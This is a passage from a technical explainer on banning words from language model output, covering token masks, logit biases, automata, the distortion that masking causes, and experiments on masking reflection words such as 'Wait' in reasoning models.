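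4. It discards improbable candidates and picks again.

The search finds the word whichever tokens spell it. The patterns can also be regular expressions, a notation for text searches, so one pattern can cover both "pot" and "Pot". Over-blocking happens only where the banned word came up. After the sampler deletes "catatonic", for example, the token "cat" becomes unlikely at that position, even as the start of "catalogue", but remains available everywhere else.

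In the same fiction test, the sampler removed all 8,000 patterns, and the writing scored slightly higher than the model's normal output. Because the model has to rewrite the deleted text, the number of tokens per second fell by 69% to 96%, depending on the length of the list. With one banned word, the sampler would rarely have to step back, so the slowdown should be much smaller.

The published sampler uses a bias instead of a mask. At strength s, it multiplies a token's probability by 10^(−10s), which is the same as adding about −23s to its logit, so even at full strength (s = 1) the bias is only about −23. If the sampler picks the same token again despite the lower probability, it deliberately lets the pattern through to avoid an endless loop. This allows a user to suppress "tapestry" in general but still get an essay about tapestries on request. A firm that has to keep a client's name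 out would need to replace the bias with a mask and remove this exception. Paech and colleagues mention that ExLlama, a program for running open models, has a similar feature that bans strings outright.

Stepping back requires control over the generation loop, which hosted services often don't provide. An application that displays text as the model writes it also has to hold back the last few words, or a reader may see the banned word before the sampler deletes it.

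Clay's method also steps back, but it looks for listed token sequences instead of checking the text. It worked in the published demonstration, where " listen" was a single token and Gemma 2 wrote "I'm here to help you" instead of "I'm here to listen". When a banned word spans several tokens, the printed code still goes back only one, so after "list" + "en" it would delete "en" and leave "list" in the text. The code can also miss a banned word that follows the start of another one. In "they list talk among their skills", the token " list" could be the beginning of "listen". When " talk" comes next, the code stops matching "listen" without checking whether " talk" is itself on the list.

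### Automata over characters

Another approach finds every token that would complete the banned string. It uses an automaton, a simple program that reads text one character at a time and updates its state. For the banned string "pot", the state records only whether the text so far ends in "p", in "po" or in neither. Before the model picks each token, the software runs every token in the vocabulary through the automaton, starting from the current state, and masks those that would produce "pot".

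| Token | Text ends in neither | Text ends in "p" | Text ends in "po" |
|---|---|---|---|
| " pot" | masked | masked | masked |
| "po" | allowed | allowed | allowed |
| "ot" | allowed | masked | allowed |
| "t" | allowed | allowed | masked |

The mask changes with the state, so the model can use "ot" and "t" except where they would complete "pot". This blocks every way of splitting "pot" into tokens without listing them.

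Koo, Liu and He (2024), in *Automata-based constraints for language model decoding*, give a general method for building such masks. They represent the conversion of tokens into characters as an automaton and combine it with a second automaton that accepts only the text the user wants to allow. They prove that any token sequence the combined automaton accepts converts to allowed text. They mainly use the method to enforce formats such as JSON, but an automaton can also check that a text doesn't contain "pot". If the software applies the masks correctly, the guarantee for one token ID therefore extends to a string.

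Speed is the main difficulty. In most formats, only a few tokens are valid at each step, while a ban allows almost the whole vocabulary, which can exceed 100,000 tokens. Koo and colleagues note that rules matching nearly any character are slow to process for this reason, and they compute some masks beforehand. That should take little computation for a single word, because "pot" needs just three masks, one for each state. *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (2025) describes another way to save time, in which tokens that start with the same characters share the first part of the computation.

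Banning "pot" as a string also blocks "spot" and "potato". A user who wants to ban only the whole word has to let the model write "pot" and then check what follows. After " pot", the automaton would mask every token that doesn't continue the word with a letter, including the space, the full stop and the end-of-text token. The model would then have to write a longer word, such as "pots" or "potato", or something that isn't a word, even where "pot" was the right word. A sampler that steps back handles this better because it can remove " pot" and choose a different word.

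### Allowing only canonical segmentations

Chatzi et al. and Vieira et al. independently proposed a sampler that rejects any token that would make the output non-canonical. To check a candidate, the sampler adds it to the output, decodes the result to text, encodes that text again, and rejects the candidate if the two lists of tokens differ. Chatzi et al. prove that, with the common types of tokenizer, a sequence that has become non-canonical stays that way whatever tokens follow, so the sampler never rejects a token that a later one would have made acceptable.

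This would work well with a mask, though neither group designed it as a way to ban words. With " pot" masked, the model could no longer spell the word as " p" + "ot", because the tokenizer would turn those letters into the single token " pot". The user would still have to ban the variants with capitals and punctuation. The mask would also block any longer word that the tokenizer splits into " pot" and other tokens.

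The effect on speed and quality appears to be small. In German translations by Qwen2.5 7B, the time per token rose from 0.018 to 0.019 seconds, and a translation quality score fell from 0.73 to 0.71.

### Other forms of the word

A string-level ban that covers only the whole word "pot" still allows "pots". The gap is larger in languages with many word endings. Jon and colleagues trained a translation model to avoid words listed in its input. In the strictest test, 9% of the banned words still appeared in exactly the banned form, and 34% appeared in some grammatical form. The model also replaced the banned Czech word "diskusi" ("discussion") with the variant spelling "diskuzi". These rates don't apply to masks because the model was trained to avoid the words, but a mask on an exact string also allows the word's other forms and spellings.

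Jon and colleagues then trained a model on word stems to cover all the endings at once. This narrowed the gap between the two counts from 25 to 17 percentage points, but more of the words appeared in exactly the banned form (22%), and translation quality fell. A mask can use stems too, but banning everything that starts with "pot" also removes "potato" and "potential". For a short word, listing the forms one by one is usually better.

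## What the model writes instead, and what it costs

When a mask removes the token a model was about to write, the sampler has to pick another, and that choice affects every later token. If a synonym was nearly as likely, readers may notice nothing. In other cases the model gives a wrong answer, repeats itself or never finishes. The result depends mostly on how probable the banned token was and whether another token can serve the same purpose.

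### Where the removed probability goes

Masking a token that has probability p multiplies the probability of every other token by 1/(1 − p). In the soup example, p is 0.84 and the factor is 6.4.

A finite bias works the same way but removes less probability from the token. In Latitude's GPT-3 example about the capital of France, a bias of −1 on " Paris" should multiply every other probability by 1.35. Latitude's published probabilities for four other tokens grew by factors of 1.30 to 1.37. " France", for example, rose from 1.9% to 2.6%.

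The usual measure of how far a distribution has moved is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It takes the logarithm of each token's new probability divided by its old one, and averages these logarithms using the new probabilities as weights. Under a mask, every remaining token has the same ratio, 1/(1 − p), so the average is simply

D = log 1/(1 − p) = −log(1 − p).

With logarithms to base 2, the result is in bits, and the soup example comes to about 2.7.

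| Removed probability | Factor for the other tokens | Distortion in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | 0.014 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.84 | 6.4 | 2.7 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 6.6 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 10 |

Over a whole text, the factors multiply and the distortions add up. Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026) call the expected total a "projection tax" in *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*. Banning a token that has a probability of 1% at each of 500 steps adds up to about 7 bits of distortion. That is more than banning " pot" causes at its one step, although no single step changes noticeably.

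### Why no other ban changes less at one step

Dividing the removed probability in any way other than proportionally, such as giving all of it to the best synonym, moves the distribution further from the original.

To see why, let P be the original distribution, Q the one after the mask, and R any other distribution that gives the banned token zero. For every allowed token, P equals Q times 1 − p. Substituting this into the divergence of R from P gives

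D(R‖P) = D(R‖Q) + log 1/(1 − p).

The last term is the distortion of the mask itself. D(R‖Q) is never negative, and it is zero only when R and Q are the same, so the mask is the unique minimum. In the soup example, the mask costs 2.68 bits. Splitting the probability evenly between " pan" and " bowl" would cost 2.85, and moving everything from " pot" to " pan" would cost 2.94. (Measured in the opposite direction, from P to the new distribution, the divergence is infinite for every ban, so it can't rank them.)

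This is a result about probabilities and not about meaning. Giving everything to " pan" might well produce a better recipe.

Lee (2025) argues in *(G)I-DLE* that setting logits to minus infinity distorts the probabilities of the allowed tokens, and that a method derived from minimizing a divergence avoids this. However, the paper gives the same formula for ordinary masking and the new method, dividing each allowed probability by the sum of the allowed probabilities.

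The code Lee describes doesn't change this. It sets the banned logits to minus infinity, then replaces the other logits with logarithms of the rescaled probabilities. That shifts every allowed logit by the same amount, which doesn't change the softmax output. The two methods could give different results if another program later multiplied the logits, as some repetition penalties do, but Lee doesn't mention such a step.

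Lee tested both on 90 open-ended questions in Korean, using four Qwen2.5 models and banning Chinese, Japanese and Russian characters. GPT-4o graded the answers from 1 to 5.

| Model | No ban | Ordinary mask | (G)I-DLE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 3.27 | 3.39 | 3.46 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 4.48 | 4.52 | 4.56 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 4.72 | 4.90 | 4.90 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 4.91 | 4.93 | 4.97 |

With 90 questions, the gaps between the last two columns are all smaller than their standard errors, so chance can explain them. Lee also reports that the new method makes quality less variable, but for the two smallest models, the scores had a higher variance than with the ordinary mask.

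A ban can help when the tokens it removes would have been mistakes. Compared with no ban, masking thousands of foreign-script tokens didn't lower any model's average score, and the 7B model's score rose from 4.72 to 4.90.

### One step at a time or the whole text

A mask makes the smallest change needed at each step, but together these changes are not the smallest that would keep the banned token out of the whole text. The mask does nothing until the model reaches a point where the banned token could come next. By then, the model has already written an opening that may make that token likely.

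Suppose a recipe can begin in two ways, each with probability 0.5. The banned token " pot" follows opening A, "You'll need a", with probability 0.9 and opening B, "Heat the stock in a", with probability 0.1.

With a mask, half the recipes still begin with A, because the ban doesn't affect the choice of opening. Those recipes then continue with words that together had a probability of 0.1 before the ban. Another method is to let the model write freely and keep only the recipes without " pot". Out of 1,000 recipes, this keeps 50 of the 500 that begin with A and 450 of the 500 that begin with B.

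| Opening | Share without a ban | Share with a mask | Share among texts that lack the token |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 50% | 10% |
| B | 50% | 50% | 90% |

Keeping only the texts that lack the token is called conditioning on its absence. It preserves the relative probabilities of all the allowed texts, which *AdapTrack* (2025) sets as the goal for constrained generation. Before the ban, an A text without " pot" had a probability of 0.05 and a B text without it 0.45, a ratio of 1 to 9. Conditioning keeps that ratio, but the mask makes the two equally likely, because it divides 0.05 by 0.1 and 0.45 by 0.9, which both equal 0.5.

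A mask can make an output much more likely than it was under the original model. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (Melcer, Gonugondla et al., 2024) gives the example of a model that writes two letters, each A or B, where "AA" is banned. If the first letter is A, the mask forces the second to be B. A model that starts with A half the time will therefore write "AB" half the time, even if it originally gave B a probability of 0.0001 after A.

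*Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) explains that to condition exactly on the banned token's absence, a sampler would have to multiply each candidate's probability by the chance that the rest of the text avoids that token. For the two recipe openings, those chances are 0.1 and 0.9. In general, nobody can compute them because they depend on every possible continuation.

For many bans, masking and conditioning give nearly the same texts. This happens when the chance of reaching the banned token is about the same whatever the model writes first, as is probably true of a rare word in a long report. The difference matters when some openings make the token almost inevitable and others avoid it.

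Conditioning isn't always what the user wants, either. It favours short texts, which have fewer chances to contain the token. If " the" made up 5% of tokens at every step, a text of 20 tokens would avoid it 36% of the time and a text of 100 tokens only 0.6% of the time. Conditioning can also steer the model away from a subject altogether. A firm that bans a client's name may want that, but someone who bans an overused adjective probably doesn't.

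### Sampling methods that account for later steps

The simplest way to condition on the banned token's absence is **rejection sampling**, in which the software generates a complete text and starts again if it contains the token. This requires no access to logits. If the token is a client's name that appears in 5% of answers, the software needs an average of 1.05 attempts per accepted answer. The average number of attempts rises steeply for common tokens. If the token has a 1% chance of appearing at each of 500 steps, only about one text in 150 would pass.

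Melcer and colleagues describe a refinement called ASAp, which records each rejected text and subtracts its probability before trying again. It works well when a few texts account for most of the failures, but when there are many ways to fail, it has to find them one by one.

The AprAD method avoids starting from the beginning each time a banned text appears. It subtracts that text's probability, then uses the acceptance rule from speculative decoding to decide how much of the text to keep, which is usually most of it. The resulting distribution is not exact, but it is closer to the ideal than a mask's. In a simulation with three equally likely letters and two banned three-letter strings, the divergence from the ideal distribution was 0.043 with masking, 0.016 with AprAD and 0.001 with ASAp. AprAD needed 1.3% more model calls than there were letters in the output, and ASAp needed 4.1% more.

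Melcer and colleagues also had Mistral 7B write short texts without a given vowel. Masking a letter removes a large share of the vocabulary, so it is much more restrictive than banning one token, but it shows clearly how a mask can damage text. Asked to summarize the history of artificial intelligence without the letter "a", the masked model wrote about "computionl modeles". It had started words that needed the letter and could only finish them without it. AprAD backtracked far enough to choose different words, and began with "The history of intelligent technology". ASAp produced only the title "History of Intelligence".

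**Sequential Monte Carlo** generates several drafts in parallel. After each step, it weights every draft, then copies drafts with high weights and drops those with low ones. With a mask, the weight for a step is 1 − p, the probability left after masking. In the recipe example, drafts with opening A get a weight of 0.1 and drafts with opening B get 0.9. Resampling a large number of drafts would turn the 50/50 split into 10/90.

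This works only if there are enough drafts. Dang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals*, reduced the number needed by training a small, simpler model to estimate which drafts can still satisfy the constraint. When Llama 3.1 8B had to write function calls in valid JSON, using 16 drafts, accuracy was 69.7% if an ordinary mask proposed the tokens and up to 71.6% with the estimates. This method took 3 to 10 times as long per token as unconstrained generation, compared with 1.08 times for an ordinary mask.

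*GrammarRL*, a 2026 paper on fixed output formats, uses a related method called adaptive weighted rejection sampling. The method gives each text a weight to correct for tokens whose probability the mask inflated.

Learning the correction in advance takes less computation. Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Parser Already Knows*, trained a small statistical model to predict whether a text will stay valid after each candidate token, and added the logarithm of that prediction to the token's logit. A simple version came closer than masking to the conditioned distribution on 12 of 14 formal grammars. It took 2.5 seconds per text, compared with 3.0 for masking, apparently because it avoided openings that forced long endings. A user would have to train a new correction for each banned word, and a word in ordinary prose may be harder to predict than a bracket in a formula.

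A diffusion language model starts from a row of blanks and fills in many positions at once. *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata* (2026) proves that, within a single step, its algorithm draws the missing tokens from exactly the model's distribution conditioned on the constraint, given the current text.

These results come from output formats and artificial examples, except for the missing-vowel texts. Someone who bans a single word in prose will rarely need more than a mask or rejection sampling.

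### How well models cope when their first choice is blocked

Kamijo and colleagues provide the broadest measurements of how masking harms a model's output, although their test, Decoding-Level Taboo, is far harsher than a ban on one token. At each step, the software checks whether the model's most probable token would start a new word. If so, it masks that token, and the model has to begin the word with its second most probable token but can then finish it freely. Harsher settings mask the top two, four or eight tokens.

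The prompt stays the same throughout and contains no instruction to avoid words, so any loss comes from the mask and not from a failure to follow instructions. The tests covered four families of open models, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, with and without instruction training.

Kamijo and colleagues took the questions a model answered correctly without the mask and measured the share it still answered correctly with the mask. The table shows this share, called retention, on GSM8K, a set of multi-step school math problems.

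| Model | No instruction training, top token masked | Instruction-trained, top token masked | Instruction-trained, top eight masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 25% | 90% | 51% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 8% | 48% | 30% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 15% | 45% | 16% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14% | 16% | about 5% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 59% | 93% | 74% |

Gemma 3 12B kept 90% of its correct answers even though it could almost never start a word the way it normally would. A ban on one ordinary word affects only a few steps in a text, so a capable, instruction-trained model should usually lose very little accuracy. Smaller models risk losing more. The smallest Qwen model, with 0.5 billion parameters, kept only 6% of its correct answers, with or without instruction training.

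Llama 3.1 8B did badly even with instruction training. Kamijo and colleagues examined 64 problems that it normally solved but failed under the mildest mask. Simple arithmetic slips were rare, and more often the model never gave a final answer or fell into a loop. In one case, it broke the number 216 into 200 + 16, then 200 + 10 + 6, and kept splitting it until it ran out of tokens. Doubling the length limit to 1,024 tokens didn't help. The 70B version did much better. With the top token masked, it kept 75% of its normal accuracy, compared with 36% for the version without instruction training.

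Kamijo and colleagues measured how much the mask disturbed a model using the drop in probability from each masked token to its replacement. For " pot" and " pan", this gap is 2.9 bits. Outside the Llama family, the instruction-trained models had larger gaps than their counterparts but still kept more correct answers, so less disturbance doesn't explain their better accuracy. With eight tokens masked, the instruction-trained OLMo and Gemma models also wrote 2.4 to 2.9 times as many tokens as usual to work around the missing words.

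There are several reasons not to apply these figures directly to an ordinary ban:

- Kamijo and colleagues tested only English, and only open models.
- They ran most models at reduced numerical precision. This usually made little difference, but with two tokens masked, Qwen2.5 14B solved 44% of the problems at 4-bit precision and 62% at 16-bit.
- The results for the largest models come from 100 questions each.
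- Taboo blocks a token only while it is among the top choices. If " Paris" drops to second place at the next word, the model can write it after all, whereas a ban on " Paris" blocks it everywhere.

Taboo therefore probably overstates the cost of banning a word with good synonyms, but it may understate the cost of banning one with none.

### Words cut off in the middle

In a separate test on 100 mathematics problems, Kamijo and colleagues masked the two most probable tokens in the middle of words but none at the starts. Accuracy fell to between 1% and 5% in all four model families. Gemma 3 12B solved 1% of the problems, compared with 81% under a stronger mask at the starts of words.

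When the banned token would start a word, the model can write a different word, but in the middle of a word it has to complete what it has begun without that token. Software that bans "catatonic" by masking its last token causes this second problem, though only where the word was about to appear. One damaged word does little harm in a report, unless it is a name or a number, where the error could mislead the reader.

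### Tokens with no substitute

Programming languages have almost no synonyms. A Python function has to begin with `def` or a similar keyword, and it normally returns its result with `return`. On HumanEval, a set of Python programming tasks, Taboo left every model with zero or nearly zero tasks retained, and the best result was one out of 102. A user who bans a common word from a model's prose should therefore check that it isn't also a keyword in the code the model writes.

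MMLU is a multiple-choice test with four options per question, each answered with a single letter. Taboo masked the letter the model was about to give, so the model had to pick something else. Accuracy fell towards the level of guessing at every model size, including 72 billion parameters. This is weak evidence about what the models knew. If the token " B" were permanently banned, a model that needed that exact token to answer B would get every question wrong where B was correct, but the other questions would mostly be unaffected.

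**The end-of-text token** has no substitute either, because no other ordinary token ends the output. Suppose an answer is complete and the model gives this token a probability of 0.999. If a minimum-length setting masks it, the sampler has to pick from tokens that had a total probability of 0.001. The same thing may happen again after the next sentence.

Masking a stop token can still be useful if the software also adds text for the model to continue from. Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) did this in *s1* with the token that ends a model's reasoning, and called the method budget forcing. Whenever the model was about to end its reasoning, the software blocked the token and added the word "Wait". In one example, the model had counted two r's in "raspberry", but after the added "Wait" it reread the question and counted three.

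On 30 problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, budget forcing raised the model's score from 50% to 57%, or two more problems solved. On 198 science questions, it raised the score from 56.6% to 59.6%. The gains levelled off once the software had blocked the stop token about six times, and blocking it too often led to repetitive loops. Budget forcing also adds the word "Wait" each time it blocks the stop token, so it is hard to tell how much the mask alone contributed. *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) adds "Wait" in the same way, in one version until the reasoning reaches an exact length.

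Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Revise, Don't Freeze*, compared a logit mask to a milder restriction on a diffusion model, LLaDA-8B. Over 64 steps, their sampler keeps the model's highest-confidence predictions and blanks out the rest. With no restriction, the model often placed an end token too early, and 20% of outputs had one in the first half of the available space.

The mildest restriction let the model predict an end token at any position, but the sampler discarded that prediction until the last step. The other two settings prevented the model from predicting an end token, either until the last step or throughout. The paper describes the end token's logits in these two settings as "zeroed", but no output contained an end token when the ban applied throughout, so it worked as a mask.

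| Treatment of the end tokens | Mathematics problems solved | Programming tasks solved | Outputs with no end token |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 64.5% | 36% | 0% |
| Predictions allowed but not kept until the last step | 70.5% | 46% | 0% |
| Masked until the last step | 65.0% | 14% | 22.9% |
| Masked throughout | 64.0% | 14% | 100% |

Delaying the end token helped, but masking it cut the programming score by more than half, probably because the model had to fill the space after a finished program with other text, which broke the code. The programming test had only 50 tasks, so 14% means seven solved and 46% means 23, but the gap is still too large to put down to chance. In an ordinary model, which writes from left to right, a minimum length does less harm because the mask ends once the text is long enough. But if the minimum is longer than the answer needs, the model still has to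 add extra text.

### Bans that produce wrong answers

If the banned token is the answer to a question, the model may give a different answer without any sign that something is missing. In an early example from Latitude's 2021 post, GPT-3 wrote "France is a country".

The two suppressed tokens, " Paris" and " par", together had a probability of 54%. The next most likely tokens, " France", " The" and " fr", had about 2% each, so there was no strong alternative. Masking the top two would roughly double the probabilities of the others, leaving " France" slightly ahead at about 4%, which is enough for greedy decoding to choose it. The model then completed the sentence in the most probable way, and the result was true but didn't answer the question.

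GPT-3 lacks the training that later chat models have, and a current model might describe the city instead. *Don't Say It!* (2026) tested language models on the party game Taboo, in which a player has to describe something without using certain words. Its mask covered every token that began a forbidden word's stem or began with that stem, so the model had to use synonyms or longer descriptions. The mask sometimes also removed words that would have suited the description. Descriptions work in a game, where the other player expects them, but they are less useful in a form with a field for the capital city.

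Newer models still lose many short factual answers under a mask. On TriviaQA, a set of general knowledge questions, Kamijo and colleagues found that the two versions of Llama 3.1 8B kept 53% and 45% of their correct answers when the mask blocked the top token at the start of each word. These questions usually have one right answer, often a name, so the model's second choice is likely to be a different name and so wrong.

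A mask can also cause a wrong answer without blocking the correct one. Reddy and colleagues asked a model to solve 3(2x − 1) = 81 and used masks to force the output into a JSON object with a single field, which left no room for intermediate steps. The model answered 27, which is the value of 2x − 1. When it could first write a draft without restrictions, it gave the correct answer, 14.

Across several tests, having the model write a draft without masks first improved accuracy considerably. A model with 1 billion parameters went from 15% to 39% on school mathematics problems that required JSON output. The draft helped because it made the required format more probable before the masks applied. For a word ban, the same method could backfire, because the draft may contain the banned word and make the model more likely to choose it again if the mask weren't there.

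## Whether banning a word stops the behaviour it signals

Some users ban a word to stop the behaviour that comes with it. A developer who masks "Wait" in a reasoning model usually wants to stop the model from rechecking work that is already correct, because the extra text takes time and costs money. This is the most closely studied case, and researchers have found that masking "Wait" and similar words usually shortens the answers, but that models often keep checking their work using different wording.

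### Cause or sign

The word may cause the rechecking. After "Wait", the model is continuing a text in which the writer has just raised an objection, and a writer who does that usually goes on to question the previous step. Budget forcing relies on this effect, as in the "raspberry" example.

"Wait" may also be only a sign of rechecking that would happen without it. The model gives "Wait" a high logit because of the preceding text. If that text contains a mistake, the mistake remains after the mask removes "Wait", and it can also raise the logits of "But" or "Actually". If "Wait" had a probability of 0.88, the mask multiplies the probability of each alternative by about 8.

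That figure is the average probability of "wait" in the answers where a small reasoning model used the word most (Ding, Chen and colleagues, 2025, *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?*). The model's wrong answers contained twice as many words of this kind as its correct ones. This doesn't show that the words caused the errors, because a hard problem can produce both.

Ding and colleagues also ran a causal test, inserting "wait" once into each of 100 answers that did not contain it. Over the next 20 positions, the probability of another "wait" rose about 100-fold. This could explain why some models express doubt many times in a row. The experiment did not test whether the model corrected more mistakes.

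*Inherited, Not Invented* (2026) comes closer to that question. It follows the use of "wait" through reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. The experiment inserted either "Wait," or the neutral "Next," after a correct step, then recorded whether the model changed a value. In the final version of OLMo-3 RL-Zero, the model changed values 1.2 percentage points less often after "Wait,", with a 95% confidence interval from −4.5 to 2.0, so there was no detectable difference. However, judges who labelled the text found revision 15.3 points more often after "Wait,", up from 6.7 points before the training.

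In this test, inserting "Wait" made the model write more text that looked like rechecking, but it didn't make the model change more numbers. We can't tell from this test whether the word helps a model repair a wrong step, because it was inserted only after correct ones.

A mask also blocks "Wait" whether it is useful or wasteful. *Oops, Wait* (2026) sorts uses of the word by whether they come before or after the probability of the answer jumps. Before the jump, "wait" tends to introduce a new idea or a correction, while after it, the word tends to introduce a second look at an answer the model has already found. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) marks 17 uses of "Wait" in one answer by a Qwen model, all of which a ban would remove. The first two led to useful corrections, while the twelfth reopened the problem statement and added about 700 tokens of fruitless work.

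### NoWait

Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency*, tested a ban they call NoWait on a wide range of models. To choose which words to ban, they ran QwQ-32B 32 times on the 2025 AIME, a US mathematics competition, split its reasoning at blank lines and collected the most frequent words. The published list has 17 entries, including "wait", "hmm", "alternatively", "check" and "verify", as well as ordinary words such as "but", "now", "other" and "any".

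For each model, they then searched the vocabulary for every token that contained one of these words, and removed unsuitable matches such as "Ohio" by hand. During generation, the software set the logits of the remaining matches to a large negative number, which is technically not a mask but has the same effect in practice.

The table shows accuracy on three mathematics competitions without and with the ban, followed by the change in output length. Wang and colleagues ran each test five times.

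| Model | AMC 2023 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 91.3% → 95.5% (−30%) | 73.3% → 71.3% (−16%) | 66.7% → 68.0% (−31%) |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 90.0% → 96.0% (−29%) | 70.0% → 69.3% (−26%) | 59.3% → 62.7% (−23%) |
| Qwen3-32B | 97.5% → 96.7% (−13%) | 81.3% → 83.3% (−16%) | 66.7% → 64.4% (−14%) |

The outputs clearly became shorter. The differences in accuracy are harder to interpret because an AIME has only 30 problems, and two percentage points are just three answers out of 150. On a set of difficult science questions, Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell from 69.2% to 63.1%.

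Accuracy also fell on tasks with images. Wang and colleagues tested two models on four image benchmarks, and all eight scores dropped. The output of Kimi-VL, the smaller model, shrank by 40% to 60%, and its accuracy fell by 3.4 percentage points on average. Its largest loss, from 34.8% to 27.5%, came on the benchmark where its output shrank most. QvQ-72B lost 0.1 to 4 points on these benchmarks. It also lost 1.9 points on one video benchmark and stayed level on another.

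In one of the published QvQ answers, the model unexpectedly got around the ban by using words from other languages. The question was how a pendulum's energy changes when someone adds an item to the experiment, ignoring friction. With the ban, the model's English text included the Chinese words for "any" and "another" and the Spanish word for "other", all of which are banned in English.

With the ban, the answer was correct and took 445 tokens instead of 2,119. The shorter text describes the video at length and then picks an option without arguing for it, whereas the original text worked through the conservation of energy. Wang and colleagues present the shorter text as more direct reasoning, but in this case the ban seems to have removed the reasoning along with the rechecking.

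In another example, Qwen3-32B still checked its work under the ban, but more briefly. It had to find positive numbers x and y with y³ = x² and (y − x)² = 4y². Without the ban, the model derived essentially the same result five times. With the ban, it discarded the invalid solution once, found x = 27 and y = 9, and checked both numbers in the original equations. Wang and colleagues conclude that NoWait reduces unnecessary reflection without preventing reflection altogether, but they base this on individual examples and don't count how often the models checked their work.

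### Larger losses in smaller models

The same ban did much more damage to smaller models, but only on hard problems. All the models below Qwen3-32B in the table learned to reason by distillation, which means training on reasoning text written by another, usually larger, model.

| Model | AMC 2023, without → with ban | AIME 2025, without → with ban |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 97.5% → 96.7% | 66.7% → 64.4% |
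| Qwen3-14B | 96.3% → 95.5% | 78.0% → 61.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 97.5% → 94.5% | 74.6% → 60.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 93.8% → 95.5% | 70.0% → 56.7% |
| Llama-Nemotron-Nano-8B | 71.5% → 72.0% | 44.7% → 33.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 73.0% → 72.0% | 40.0% → 31.3% |

Wang and colleagues attribute the losses to distillation. They think a distilled model has learned "wait" as part of the structure of its reasoning, and that the structure breaks down without the word. Size could also explain the losses, because every distilled model in the table is smaller than Qwen3-32B, the only one trained directly with reinforcement learning. Within the Qwen3 family, though, the 14B model lost the most. Some of this may be noise, since the 14B model normally outscored the 32B model by 11 points on the same 30 problems.

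If Wang and colleagues are right, the word does more than signal a check in these models. The models may need it to begin one, at least on problems where checking matters.

### Measuring the checking that remains

Yu and colleagues at Kyoto University measured how much checking remained after a ban. They used two distilled DeepSeek models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and compared a mask with an instruction ban, where the prompt includes an instruction not to use the words. Their list of about thirty words includes "I", "we" and "let", so it too goes well beyond expressions of doubt. The table gives the accuracy of a single attempt, averaged over five runs.

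| Model and ban | BIG-Bench Hard (varied reasoning tasks) | MMLU-Pro (academic questions) | AIME 2024 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, no ban | 28.0% | 7.7% | 15.1% | 78.6% |
| 1.5B, instruction | 33.1% | 9.4% | 6.7% | 78.2% |
| 1.5B, mask | 28.5% | 8.9% | 10.1% | 75.6% |
| 7B, no ban | 63.7% | 38.7% | 21.6% | 91.2% |
| 7B, instruction | 61.6% | 32.7% | 23.3% | 87.7% |
| 7B, mask | 66.0% | 41.5% | 23.4% | 89.5% |

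The mask raised accuracy on the two general benchmarks and lowered it on GSM8K. On AIME, the smaller model's score fell by a third, while the larger model's rose slightly.

The length limit may account for some of the gains. Yu and colleagues stopped every output at 4,096 tokens, and an answer cut off before it is finished is usually wrong, so a ban that shortens answers helps more of them finish in time. Wang and colleagues tested the same 7B model on the same AIME problems with a limit of 32,768 tokens, and their ban lowered accuracy from 34.7% to 26.7%. The two studies banned different lists of words, but the comparison suggests that the gain Yu and colleagues found depends on the short limit.

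The same caution applies to the results of Ding and colleagues, who banned eight words and phrases in the 1.5B model with a limit of 8,192 tokens. Without the ban, the model's answers to the 2024 AIME averaged 7,410 tokens, so many of them must have hit the limit. The ban shortened answers by about a third across six mathematics benchmarks. They report that average accuracy was practically unchanged, although the six scores they list average 41.5% without the ban and 40.9% with it.

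To test whether the choice of masked words matters, Yu and colleagues also masked random words and words about as frequent as the reflection words. Both models scored higher on every benchmark with the reflection words masked than with either control set masked. For the 7B model on BIG-Bench Hard, the scores were 66.0% with the reflection words masked, 61.5% with random words and 64.9% with similarly frequent words. However, the control lists include words that many word problems need, such as "first", "total" and "left", so the control scores may be lower because masking those words does more harm.

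Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025) found the opposite in *Demystifying Reasoning Dynamics with Mutual Information*. They looked for the steps at which a model's hidden state carried the most information about the correct answer, and identified the tokens associated with those steps. Setting the probability of these tokens to zero clearly lowered accuracy in mathematics, while doing the same to random tokens had little effect. However, many of the identified tokens are connecting words such as "So", "Then" and "Therefore", which matter more in a proof than "Hmm" does. A token chosen at random from a large vocabulary is also usually rare, so banning it would change little. These results therefore don't show that "Wait" itself is necessary.

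The Kyoto study focused mainly on the reflection that remained. GPT-5.4-mini classified each answer by whether it contained checking during the reasoning, after a first answer, at both points or not at all. Recalculating a step or trying another method counted as checking, but a statement of confidence did not.

With the mask, a large share of the 7B model's answers on BIG-Bench Hard and MMLU-Pro still contained checking. On GSM8K, Yu and colleagues compared answers to the same questions with and without each ban. Hardly any answers that had contained checking lost it under the mask, but many did under the instruction. On MMLU-Pro, however, the instruction made "wait" more frequent in some cases. These results come from different benchmarks, but they suggest that an instruction can reduce checking even if the word remains, and that a mask removes the word without stopping the checking.

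Most of the sample reflections in the AI judge's instructions contain the word "Wait", so the judge may have overlooked some checking written without it. The effect may therefore have been larger than it looked. The smaller model's checking was less stable. Yu and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways to phrase a check, which would fit the results of Decoding-Level Taboo.

### Biases on thousands of tokens

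Cohen, Samanta and colleagues (2026) showed in *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias* that a much wider intervention than a single-token ban can change how much a model writes. They learned a finite bias for each token in the vocabulary and added the same biases at every step.

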